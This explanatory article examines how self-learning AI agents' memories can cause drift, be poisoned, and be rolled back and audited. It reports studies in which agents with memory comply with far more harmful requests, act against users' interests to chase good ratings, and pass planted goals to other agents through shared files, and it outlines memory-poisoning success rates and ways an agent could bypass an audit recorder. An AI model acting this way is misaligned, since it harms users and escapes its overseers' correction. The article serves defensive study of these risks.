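These rules will not affect most agents soon. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. They probably would not cover an ordinary coding assistant.

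CERRE also describes a case that advance approval wouldn't catch. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold according to the first one's estimate. The first vendor then retrains its model on more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But the alarm system's makers had tuned it to the old estimates, so the unchanged system may now miss patients it used to catch.

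## Does approving items one at a time keep the whole agent safe?

In the hospital example, the approved retraining was an improvement on its own, and the harm came from how another system used the result. Lessons inside a single agent can also cause harm together even if each is acceptable on its own. A gate that checks one candidate at a time relies on the assumption that acceptable items add up to an acceptable agent. This assumption can fail without any attacker, and even when every stored item is true.

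### Ten true notes about refunds

Suppose a customer-service agent handles 200 conversations in a month. It gives 12 customers a refund, and 10 of them (83%) leave five stars. Of the other 188, 150 (80%) also leave five stars, so refunds make little difference to the ratings. But the agent records only what seems worth remembering, and it saves ten notes such as "Parcel two days late. Refunded the order. Customer left five stars."

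A reviewer would have no reason to reject any of these notes. Each is accurate and has a clear source, and the pattern appears across ten different customers, so a gate that counts independent evidence would pass them too. But an agent that reads all ten before each conversation may start offering refunds to people who only wanted a tracking number. The notes don't mention the 150 customers who were happy without a refund, or how much the refunds cost.

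Comparing each new note with the older ones wouldn't help much, because no single pair of notes is a problem in this case. It would also mean checking many pairs, since a store of 200 notes contains 19,900 of them.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called MemForm. In MemForm's controlled tests, changing which experiences an agent kept, or the order in which it consolidated them, could change its behaviour even though each experience was valid.

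### A coding agent that refused less

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of drift in a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from RedCode-Gen, a safety benchmark. They tested it with no memory, with the strategies in its context, and with the strategies plus a reminder that memories are for reference only.

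| | No memory | With memory | With memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

An "attack" here is a user's harmful request, and nobody had tampered with the memory. In the remaining quarter of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced what the user asked for. The strategies came from fixing bugs, so someone reading them one by one would probably have found nothing dangerous.

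Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relies on past experience without reflecting on it. But they compared the strategies with an empty memory, not with neutral text of the same length. Some of the change may therefore come from how much coding advice the model was given, and a gate that judges content would not prevent that part.

A second experiment came closer to the refund example. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a list of earlier actions and ratings followed by a new request. None of the models tested responded unsafely without the lists. When given them, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases by repeating whatever had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The same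 reminder lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The change can also be sudden. A service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each test had only ten requests, so the exact round means little. The case gives some support to reviewing items one at a time, because a reviewer who knew the refund policy could have rejected the note about that refund.

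Procedures can pass inspection and still go wrong in the next task. In another experiment, agents built on eight models made a tool for one job and then reused it in a similar but more sensitive one. The outcome was unsafe in 56–76% of cases, depending on the model. In 20–40% of cases, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new job needed. In a separate example, an agent had a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where a patient's age and postal code can still identify them.

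Even a harmless-looking workflow had this effect. An automatic search for a better way to solve coding problems produced a workflow that makes three attempts and selects one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, including more detailed harmful ones.

### Do newer models drift too?

Most of them did as of early 2026. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a 40-case test of the same design on 11 newer models. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across those models.

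| Area | No memory | With memory | With memory and a prompt-based fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Ten of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in 90–100% of the customer-service cases. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any area, with or without memory. This kind of drift is therefore not inevitable, and an operator's choice of model could matter as much as the choice of gate.

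The prompt-based fix was unreliable. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales from 100% to zero but left the rate in customer service at 100%, and it raised two other models' unsafe rates in sales by 20 percentage points. An operator who tested GPT-5.2 only on sales conversations could easily have thought the fix had solved the problem.

These results need some caution. With ten cases per area, one case moves a model's score by ten points. The sales figure was high even without memory, so many of those responses had nothing to do with past lessons. The work also comes from Shanghai AI Lab and shares some researchers with the lab's 2025 study, so it isn't an independent replication. Most importantly, the researchers designed the histories to contain a misleading pattern. The tests show how models respond to such a history, but they don't measure how often ordinary work produces one.

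Liu and colleagues also found some contrary evidence. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite their own memories and core instructions. The researchers then tested the agents' resistance to malicious outside instructions and concluded that this interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance." But two days is a short time, and resisting outside instructions is a different skill from noticing one's own bad habits.

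### Feedback that rewards shortcuts

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users reward the wrong behaviour. It gave nine models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, so it does not show whether true notes alone can cause drift. But the misleading entries were mostly accurate. They left out a caveat or overgeneralised from a success, so a reviewer might well approve them.

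Each case had three rounds of related questions, and the software stored the agent's answers between rounds. In some runs a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in the third round of the question tasks.

| Model | Without biased feedback | With biased feedback | Feedback, plus safety instructions | Feedback, plus instructions and a correction tool |
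|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59% | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 80% | 66% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 77% | 64% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 83% | 54% | 27% |

The correction tool was the most effective remedy. It let the agent check a memory at the moment of use and rewrite it if it was misleading, and in these tasks the agent could also search the web to check the facts. Even with the tool, GPT-5's unsafe share rose from 16% in the first round to 46% in the third when feedback was biased.

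The effect of memory was much less clear when agents carried out workflows, such as sending messages and sharing files. Qwen3-32B was unsafe in 89.2% of third-round workflow cases both with and without memory. Its unsafe rate rose from round to round in both conditions, which suggests that the later tasks were harder. If an agent's safety score falls over time, its operator should run the same tasks with an empty memory before blaming the lessons.

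Drift can also make an agent less useful instead of more dangerous. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote an agent's own action log back into its history for three rounds. The model that maintained the memory created 171 records about permissions that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when the researchers added neutral text instead. For example, the model might interpret a line about passing a request to a manager as a grant of permission.

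Unauthorised actions rose by less than three points, but the share of legitimate actions the agent carried out ended 14.3 points below the control. A safety test that counts only forbidden actions would have missed most of this damage. The loss was largest in the cybersecurity tasks, where the final memories also held fewer of the genuine permissions.

### The same problem in training data

Item-by-item approval is no safer for lessons trained into the model's weights. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they invented, and every model became less safe. This happened even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter looking for harmful examples would have had nothing to remove. In one case, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

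Even a small share of bad examples can have a large effect. Liu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into clean training data for four open models, then measured dishonesty as how often each model, under pressure, contradicted what it otherwise stated as true. With 1% bad examples, the rate was about 30 points higher than before the training for Qwen3-235B and about 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B.

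Part of that rise could come from the training itself, since the comparison is with the untrained model. Still, a filter with GovMem's 3.2% false-promotion rate would let through three times the share of bad examples that accompanied these increases.

### When somebody plants the memory

Memory poisoning is the deliberate version of the same problem, and here single items matter more. Lin and colleagues, several of whom work for the memory company MemTensor, collect success rates from many attack studies in their survey and warn against comparing them directly. One method succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored material altered, but the attacker needed write access to the store. Another needed only a single interaction with the agent. It succeeded in 35.6% of all attempts, and in 76.6% of those in which the agent retrieved the planted item.

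Scanning candidates for malicious content is the obvious defence, but it has done poorly in some tests. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tried 40 harmful items on the process by which Hermes learns from its own work. They report that all 40 persisted and that the security scanner blocked one. Those two counts are hard to reconcile, but on either reading the scanner stopped almost nothing. (Persisting is not the same as doing harm, because the agent might never retrieve an item or might ignore it.)

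A scanner looks for signs of an attack, and a plain false statement has none. "The team now uses the shared database for tests" looks the same whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) therefore assigns trust by the channel an item arrived through, which software can usually record even when it can't tell whether the item is true.

### Shutting out untrusted sources

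OpenClaw applies this idea strictly in its nightly job. Before the model sees the candidates for `MEMORY.md`, the software removes every one whose recorded source is untrusted or belongs to the system. Excluding untrusted items is better than lowering their scores, because a high score can't override the exclusion. With a 0.1-point penalty for coming from a web page, a candidate that would otherwise score 0.9 would still clear the threshold of 0.75, and an attacker could try to raise the score by making the page relevant to as many searches as possible.

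Approving items one at a time leaves several gaps. Candidates derived from the agent's own work remain eligible for promotion. If the agent reads a page and writes a conclusion in its own words, a rule based on source labels works only if the conclusion keeps the page's label. An owner can exclude sessions from certain channels, but this doesn't erase candidates that are already waiting or stop the agent from writing to a memory file directly.

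The rule also excludes true information. If a supplier's website announces that an interface will change next month, the agent may have to look that up every time. Lin and colleagues describe a milder approach, which penalizes items from untrusted sources in the retrieval ranking. Stronger penalties could restore accuracy after an attack, but they could also push out legitimate evidence.

The ten refund notes would pass through this gate untouched, as they came from the agent's own trusted conversations.

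### Authority that the writer can't set

The other structural defence prevents the model from approving its own notes. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) screens requests to a model or agent and learns from earlier attacks. A language model writes each new entry in MEMBRANE's memory, but ordinary software decides whether to accept it by checking its format, whether it duplicates another entry, and whether there is room.

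In a poisoning test, the attack success rate against MEMBRANE changed by less than one point. MEMBRANE also refused only 7–14% of harmless agent tasks, while earlier guards refused 28–85%. But its memory holds descriptions of attacks, a much narrower subject than what a working agent might learn. Its software checks only the form of an entry, so a well-formed mistake could still get in.

*ClawMMU* (2026) applies the separation to authority, meaning what a memory may justify. The lowest level is evidence, which the model may read but not act on, and the highest is policy, which the owner has approved. When the agent derives a memory *m* from inputs *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the new memory gets the lowest authority among them:

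*a*(*m*) = min(*a*(*o*₁), …, *a*(*o*ₙ))

ClawMMU counts the model itself as an input, always at the lowest level, because text the model has read may have influenced what it writes. Everything the model writes therefore starts as evidence, and only the owner can raise its level, either directly or through advance approval.

This fixes a weakness of labels inside the text, which a model can drop when it condenses a note. In an earlier example, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the words "a third-party report says". The condensed note may still be true, but it no longer shows that a third party supplied the claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* isolates this kind of loss by keeping the claim and the later task the same and changing only the source.

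*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) records each memory's source in data that the model writing the memory can't edit. It assigns the source one of six levels, from unknown to system, and compares that level with the risk of the action. An agent could then use a forum post to choose where to look for a bug, but not to justify deleting a database. *MemLineage* (2026) blocks a sensitive action based on a memory with an untrusted ancestor if the link between them is strong enough.

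These guarantees depend on correct records and on somebody having classified the risks properly. MemLineage also has to link each note to its source, which is harder after several rounds of summarising. And if everything starts as evidence, the owner must approve each memory before the agent can act on it, which brings back the nine hours of reviewing a week and the careless approvals that result.

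Authority also doesn't guarantee truth, so an owner can approve a false note. A risk check probably wouldn't stop the refund habit either, because each €20 refund is a small, reversible action that the agent is allowed to take. The loss becomes serious only when the agent makes a thousand such refunds.

### Memories shared between agents

A promotion gate checks only the lessons entering its own memory store. If agents can also leave files or messages for one another, a lesson can spread without going through the gate.

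Some alignment researchers worry that agents could use such channels to pass on goals as well as information. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) considers an agent that can't achieve an unwanted goal in its current session and writes it into memory, where a later agent that doesn't have the goal may read it and act on it. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes experiments by Das and colleagues in which agents could pass a goal even to a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents used shared files instead.

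There are three reasons to be cautious about this argument. First, the researchers put the goals in the agents' system prompts themselves, so the experiments show that a goal can be passed on. They don't show that deployed agents develop such goals. Second, copies of one model share the same weights. If training had produced an unwanted goal, every copy would already have it, and memory would only give the copies a way to coordinate or wait for an opportunity. Third, a person could at least find a goal written in plain text.

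The argument for caution about shared memory is more convincing for goals that arise during use, because those start in a single agent. A habit of giving refunds is a modest example. If 50 service agents share a memory store, one agent's notes from a lucky month of giving refunds reach the other 49 without any agent intending it. The case for caution therefore seems strong for ordinary drift, but for hidden goals it is still mostly a warning.

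One sensible response is to treat sharing as a new promotion. The survey mentions Zep Agent Skills, a system for stored skills, where a skill published to another group's library must pass a second check there. The record of past runs shows why the first group learned the skill, but the receiving group still has to decide whether its own agents should use it.

### Testing the whole memory

The studies of drift by Shao and Liu and their colleagues compared agents with and without memory, but not agents with and without a promotion gate. A direct test of item-by-item approval would send the same stream of work to four versions of one agent:

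1. One keeps no memory between tasks.
2. One stores every candidate.
3. One stores only what the gate promotes.
4. One stores the same number of candidates as the gated version, chosen at random.

The random version controls for memory size, because a gate also makes the memory smaller. If the gated agent drifts less than the one that stores everything, but no less than the random one, the benefit comes from having fewer notes rather than from choosing them well.

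After every 50 promotions, say, the researchers would freeze a copy of each memory and load all of it, or let the agent search it if that is how the agent normally works. They would then run tests reserved for these checks, without letting the agent learn from them. The tests should include harmful requests, legitimate jobs and everyday temptations, such as a customer who is slightly annoyed but hasn't asked for a refund.

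About 40 tests per version would reliably detect drift as large as a jump from 0.6% to 20.6% in unsafe responses, but detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take nearly 800. Running more tests on one memory doesn't remove the need to test memories built from separate histories, because a chance event can send a history off course, as the unreasonable refund seems to have done. If that happens to one history in ten, a set of ten still has a 35% chance of containing no such case. The whole experiment would need to run dozens of times, probably with simulated customers to keep the cost down.

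If the gated agents stayed close to the ones with no memory, approving single items would seem to be adequate protection, at least for that kind of work. If they drifted about as far as the agents that stored everything, operators would do better to test the loaded memory before each batch of promotions takes effect than to build a better gate on single items.

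## Can a bad promotion be undone?

If mistakes were easy to reverse, an operator could skip much of the work of building better gates and testing the whole memory. A loose gate would then be reasonable, because the agent would learn quickly and someone could remove the errors later. How loose the gate can be depends on how long a bad item stays in use and how much of the damage the operator can repair.

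The first section's threshold makes this explicit once the harm is broken into its parts. With *p* again the probability that a candidate is good, *G* the gain if it is and *L* the loss if it isn't, the gate should promote when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

where *L* is the loss per use times the number of uses before detection, plus the cost of repair.

As an illustration, suppose *G* is 10, each use of a bad item does 1 unit of harm, and repair adds none. If somebody detects the error after 5 uses, *L* is 5 and *p* must exceed 5/15, or one third. If detection takes 90 uses, *L* is 90 and *p* must exceed 0.9. The same gate could therefore be far too strict for one memory store and far too loose for another. If detection takes 5 uses but repair adds 20 units of harm, *L* is 25 and the threshold is about 0.71.

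### What remains after deleting a note

Undoing a promotion can mean restoring the store to an earlier version, removing one item and everything derived from it, or repairing the effects of the agent's actions while it relied on the item. An operator may be able to do one of these but not the others.

Suppose an agent misreads a configuration file and notes that the team runs its tests against the shared database. A background job turns the note into a scripted procedure that resets that database and then runs the tests. Agents run the script 40 times and write two new notes from those runs, one that the sample data is often missing in the morning and another that the full tests take eleven minutes.

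Somebody then finds the original note and deletes it. The script still resets the shared database, and both new notes are still in memory. The note about missing data is accurate, but the data was missing because the agents had wiped it.

With a loss of 1 per use, the 40 runs put the threshold at 0.8. If the script survives the cleanup and runs another 50 times before anyone connects it to the deleted note, the total is 90 and the threshold rises to 0.9. The count of uses before detection should therefore continue until the operator finds the last harmful descendant.

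### Restoring an earlier version

Developers can roll back Claude's memory stores to an earlier version or redact content from the history, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the feature as a public beta. A log also shows which agent and session each memory came from.

That is enough to deal with the original note, but it doesn't directly identify the two later notes, which came from other sessions. To find them, a developer would need to know what those sessions had read. Anthropic gives agents access to a store through their ordinary file tools, so the session transcripts should show which memories an agent opened before it wrote a new one. With some effort, a developer could reconstruct the chain from those transcripts.

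OpenClaw saves a copy of the previous `MEMORY.md`, which protects the owner against one night of bad promotions, but the documented rollback commands don't restore that copy. They remove only the candidates and diary entries that the owner imported from old notes or sessions.

Restoring `MEMORY.md` also leaves the daily note in place, so the next nightly job could promote the same line again. The owner can use the promoted entry's source reference to find the line and delete it from the note. In OpenClaw, the owner can also mark the session the line came from as forgotten, so that later scans skip that session.

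A full restore also discards good lessons. If a store gains 20 entries a day and the error is nine days old, restoring the version from before the error loses about 180 later entries. A full restore can also bring back information that somebody deliberately deleted since then. The survey by Lin and colleagues therefore defines a correct rollback as the old memory with today's deletions and access rules applied.

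Undoing a bad promotion may require restoring more than the visible text, because a single update can also change version records, pointers and event records in several places. *MemTxn* (2026), a system for controlling memory updates, therefore restores the complete earlier state after a fault.

Old versions are also useful for selective repair. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills that models had rewritten thirty times without feedback on the results. The rewrites gradually lost content, and performance fell. Restoring only the lost items that the model didn't already know recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench. Restoring everything helped about as much but made the skills longer.

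Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose SSGM, a framework in which software can rebuild an agent's memory from a raw log of events. They call it a "conceptual governance architecture" and support it with formal analysis, so it is better read as a design than as evidence of how well rebuilding works.

Rebuilding would also be difficult in the database example. The log would include the 40 runs of the bad script, and a model that read them again could easily write the same two notes. The operator would have to exclude those runs first, which would require knowing which sessions the original note affected.

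### Finding everything derived from a bad item

Software can find an item's descendants if it records how each item came about. The procedure has five steps:

1. Whenever an agent writes an item, record its parents, meaning the memories, procedures and session material that the agent used.
2. When somebody finds a bad item, mark it, then mark its children, their children and so on until no new descendants turn up.
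3. Withhold the marked items from new sessions.
4. Re-test each marked item without relying on the bad one. Restore the items that pass and remove the rest.
5. List the actions that agents took while using marked items, so that somebody can repair the effects.

In the example, the second step marks the script and both later notes. The script should fail its re-test. The note about missing data should go too, because the data will stop disappearing once the resets stop. The note about eleven minutes can stay if the tests take that long on the correct database.

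*MemTX* automates much of this. When somebody retracts a belief, the system revokes the beliefs derived from it. It quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies, which it can later rebuild from the sources that remain. This is stricter than re-testing because the system revokes derived beliefs even if they are true.

Testing removals one at a time can be misleading. *R²Orch* (2026), a study that gradually withdraws an agent's skills, gives the example of two skills that each let the agent complete the same task. The agent still succeeds when either one is removed, so both look unnecessary, but it fails when both are removed. An operator should therefore test all the planned removals together and keep the removed items in case one has to be restored.

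Deciding what counts as a parent is harder. The agent may leave some parents out if it names them itself. If software instead records everything the agent could see, almost any item may count as a descendant of almost any other.

The survey by Lin and colleagues reports a test of the second approach using LinEra, a system that makes an item's recorded descendants unreadable when somebody deletes the item. The researchers deleted 1% of the turns in ten LoCoMo conversations. When a model had written its memories from whole sessions, this erased 73.0% of the memories, and the F1 score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model had written them from four turns at a time, it erased 3.8%, and F1 fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

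The second result is close to what simple arithmetic predicts, since four turns have about a 4% chance of including at least one deleted turn. Memories written from small pieces of history are therefore much easier to clean up. If memories are written from whole sessions, re-testing every descendant could be nearly as much work as starting again.

### How much performance a cleanup recovers

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Their agent went through the tasks five times and kept every skill it wrote. It wrote new skills with the existing library in its context, so a bad skill could influence later ones.

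The agent solved 48% of the tasks in the first round and peaked in the third, but it had lost most of the gain by the fifth. The researchers then removed eight harmful skills, first alone and then with all their descendants.

| Skill library | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Third round (105 skills) | 62.3% |
| Fifth round (179 skills) | 50.0% |
| Fifth round, without the eight harmful skills | 51.7% |
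| Fifth round, without those eight and all their descendants | 56.7% |

Deleting the eight skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 lost points (about 14%; the paper's introduction gives 17%, which comes from rounded figures). Deleting their descendants as well recovered 6.7 points, just over half of the loss. In one case, a skill for resolving git conflicts had led to two more skills for related jobs. Deleting the first skill left both in place, and the agent kept failing four of the seven git tasks in a separate test set.

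The results fit the idea that descendants matter, but the exact shares are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are about 30 points wide, and 1.7 points is less than one task in 50. The remaining 5.6 points could be due to harmful skills outside the eight families, the removal of some useful descendants during cleanup, or something else.

Restoring the third-round library should bring back roughly the third-round score, because the model's weights hadn't changed. The agent would lose 74 later skills, but on these tasks those skills had made it worse overall. Shang and colleagues' conclusion that no later operation can restore the earlier performance is therefore too strong.

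Their stronger argument for a strict gate is that it produced a better library than any they could have restored. The gate tested each skill alone and then with others. The resulting agent solved 72% of the tasks it had learned from, so the figure is optimistic. On 200 shorter tasks from another benchmark, the gated library scored 69.0%, the ungated one 65.5%, and a set of three basic handwritten skills 57.5%. An operator with short tasks might reasonably accept the looser gate.

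MemTX's cleanup results are much better, but its tests mostly supplied the links between records. In 24 simulated refund episodes, it carried out all the required retractions with four of the five models and 96% of them with the weakest, and it prevented every harmful refund. Removing the cascade that withdraws descendants lowered success on a separate set of 90 cases by about 11 points.

In a harder set of tests, agents copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX and all eight competing methods failed every case with every model. With GPT-5.5, they failed because the agent didn't declare the private record as a parent, so there was no link to follow.

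Finding and removing bad records also doesn't guarantee a correct replacement. In a scripted version of the hardest chains, MemTX withdrew everything it should have but failed to reconstruct the final belief within its budget.

### Plans based on old facts

A correction can come too late for a plan that an agent has already written. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores a plan to ship an order before the customer cancels. A second agent loads the latest versions of both the plan and the requirement, but it follows the plan and ships the order anyway.

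Chen and colleagues say that such a plan lacks derivation currency. For each input *x* that an action depends on, let *F*(*x*) be the version behind the plan, *C*(*x*) the version the acting agent holds and *H*(*x*) the current version. The agent's memory is fresh if *C*(*x*) = *H*(*x*), but the plan is current only if

*F*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every input *x*

If the cancellation created version 4 of the requirement, *C* and *H* are both 4 while *F* is still 3.

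PlanFence stores links in each plan to the exact versions of its inputs. Before a protected action, it follows these links and requests the current version of each input from its owner. If an input has changed, the agent may replan once. PlanFence then checks the new plan and blocks the action if the plan still doesn't match the current versions. MemTX works in the other direction, from a retracted record to its descendants, so it needs an index of them.

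PlanFence was tested on 30 workflows with five agents each, in which a requirement changed after the plan was written. It completed all 30 correctly. A version that checked only whether memory was fresh acted on the old plan every time.

That comparison favours PlanFence, because the other version refreshed its memory only after the agent had chosen an action. When the agent refreshed first, it changed its action correctly in 28 of 30 cases. It still completed none of the tasks, because another agent working from old information undid the correct action. The problem can also arise without an inserted change. In 15 of 30 separate runs without any checks, the acting agent held the new requirement but still took the wrong action from the old plan.

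Chen and colleagues measured a delay of 0.14 to 0.24 seconds per action over simulated mobile connections, which is acceptable before shipping an order. However, the application has to record the links and declare which inputs matter. An input that changes again during replanning is also a problem. In a small live test of this case, PlanFence blocked all nine attempts, which is safe but leaves the work undone.

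### Repairing what the agent did

Correcting the memory and the plans doesn't restore the shared database. The operator may have a backup, but colleagues could still lose whatever they added after it was made. Some actions can't be undone with a backup, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong customer.

When a belief is retracted, MemTX marks the reversible actions that followed from it for compensation and records the others as effects that have already escaped. It only logs that compensation is due, so somebody still has to carry it out. ChronoMem, a snapshot system described in the survey by Lin and colleagues, doesn't address such outside effects. Reverting a model's weights doesn't undo them either.

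This limits the case for a loose gate. If a single use of a bad script could destroy data worth 990, and *G* is still 10, *p* must exceed 0.99 even if somebody notices immediately. Fast detection mainly helps with items whose harm builds up gradually, such as a note that sends the agent to the wrong folder.

A second check just before the agent acts can lower the expected loss. MemTX blocks irreversible actions while certain new beliefs are still provisional, including any the agent itself has written but not yet committed. In the database example, this block might have delayed the first reset, but it wouldn't have helped once the system had accepted the false note.

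### Measuring detection and cleanup

An operator deciding how loose a gate can be needs to measure how many times agents use a bad item before anyone detects it, and what share of the items derived from it a cleanup finds. The rollback tests by Shang and colleagues start after someone has identified the harmful skills, so they can't be used to measure the first number.

An operator could plant wrong but harmless notes in a copy of a working memory store, let agents and reviewers work as usual, and count how often each note is used before somebody corrects it. If software logged everything agents read before writing, the operator could trace which notes were derived from the planted ones and check how many of them the cleanup found. If it found 45 of 50 derived notes, its detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%.

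The operator should use the average number of uses before detection, not the median. Suppose nine out of ten errors last 5 uses and the tenth lasts 900. The median is 5, which suggests a threshold of one third, but the average is 94.5, which puts the threshold just above 0.9. Expiring unused lessons wouldn't catch the long-lived error. The average should also include errors still undetected at the end of the trial, counting at least the uses they have had so far. Leaving them out will make the gate too loose.

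## What can an auditor establish?

An auditor usually arrives after the fact and has to work from what the operator kept. Suppose a coding agent has wiped a database, and its memory holds 10,000 items. For each suspicious-looking item, the auditor wants to know why the gate promoted it and how it has affected the agent's behavior. Good records can establish why the item was promoted, but measuring its effect takes an experiment. A log can show that the agent read the item before acting, but not whether the agent would have acted differently without it.

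### A record for every promotion

Here is what a useful record might contain for the container lesson, with invented values:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate text | "Start the database container before running the tests." |
| Sources | Session of 4 May, steps 12 to 19, with a digest of each |
| Scope | This repository |
| Gate version | 2.3 |
| Scores | 0.767 (minimum 0.75), four recalls, three distinct queries |
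| Decision | Sent to review on 5 May, promoted on 6 May |
| Reviewer | J. Ortiz, who saw the text and the sources |
| Parents | The agent's daily note of 4 May |
| Expiry | 4 August, or any change to the test configuration |

The gate version is easy to leave out, but it lets the auditor list everything version 2.3 promoted if someone later finds a bug in that version.

Software has to save a memory's sources when it writes the memory. OpenClaw warns that entries written before it tracked source sessions may have no record of their origin, and it doesn't reconstruct the missing history. Recording the source only in the note's text is also risky. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that agents misattribute facts and invent authority for them when plain-text memory loses its sources.

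The auditor also needs the history as it stood when the agent wrote the memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* judges a memory against what was available then. By that standard, the container lesson was a sound promotion in May even if the team changed its database in June. The fault would be in the expiry rule or the check at use, and a stricter gate wouldn't have helped.

Even with a complete record, an auditor can't verify everything about a memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the checks on a memory write by how definite the answer can be. Software can check whether the sources meet the gate's rules, but a model assigns the label for how much authority the memory carries. Software can check whether a memory is true only if some test can settle it. For the container lesson, that test would be a run without the container. Many memories have no such test, so the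 record shows only that the gate followed its own rules.

### Asking OpenClaw why

An owner can run `openclaw memory promote-explain "database container"` to find a candidate by its text, path or key and see a breakdown of its score, which helps explain why OpenClaw would or wouldn't promote it. To look up a note that OpenClaw has already promoted, the owner adds `--include-promoted`.

The `promote-explain` command never shows entries from untrusted sources, because OpenClaw removes them before it ranks anything. An owner therefore can't use it to find out why a line from a supplier's website didn't make it into memory. The nightly reports don't help either, because their counts of rejected candidates include only those that reached promotion.

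The signals also change over time. Recency falls every day and each new search can add to the recall count, so a breakdown computed in August may differ from the one used to promote the note in May. To make an audit possible, the software has to store the scores when it makes the decision.

### A log that the agent can't rewrite

These records prove little if the agent can edit them. An agent that can write to both its memory and the log could change a note and its record together, whether because of a planted instruction or while tidying up, and the auditor would find no mismatch. The log should therefore be append-only, and software outside the agent should write the entries.

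A hash chain makes changes visible. Each entry stores a digest computed from its own content and the previous entry's digest:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which gives a completely different result if one character changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. If someone changes the reviewer's name in entry 212 of 500, the check fails at entry 212.

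An administrator could get around this by changing entry 212 and recomputing every digest from there on, or by cutting off the last 50 entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes such a log for biosecurity screening, points out that the start of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the shortened log would pass. The remedy is to keep the latest digest and the entry count with somebody else. *aiAuthZ* (2026) provides the latest digest on request so that operators can store it in an outside system that doesn't allow changes. If an operator does this once a day, the auditor can trust everything up to the last deposit, but an administrator could still rewrite entries added since.

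The overhead is small. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median delay of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per event, so a run with a thousand events adds about half a megabyte. A company with a million such runs a day would store about half a terabyte daily.

A bigger problem is that an event may never reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) rules out completeness as a goal and guarantees only that nobody can alter recorded events unnoticed. An agent could bypass the recorder by changing a memory file with a shell command. An auditor can catch some of these cases by comparing the memory store with the log, since any item without a matching entry must have bypassed the recorder.

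A store that refused unlogged writes would be better. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a design with this requirement, in which each new version of a memory and its log entry must succeed or fail together. The auditor should still test whether the recorded sources are complete. In their survey, Lin and colleagues suggest comparing these sources with traces from controlled runs, where the auditor knows what the agent read.

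### Replaying past work without the item

To find out what an item has changed, the auditor can rerun past tasks without it:

1. Restore the files, tools and memory to their state before the task.
2. Run the task several times with the memory unchanged.
3. Run it the same number of times with the item removed.
4. Compare how often the harm occurs.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to find memories that an attacker has planted. It scores each memory's influence as the harm in the original event minus the harm when the agent answers without that memory. It combines this with a second score, which rises when a memory contradicts similar ones, and removes the memories that rank highest.

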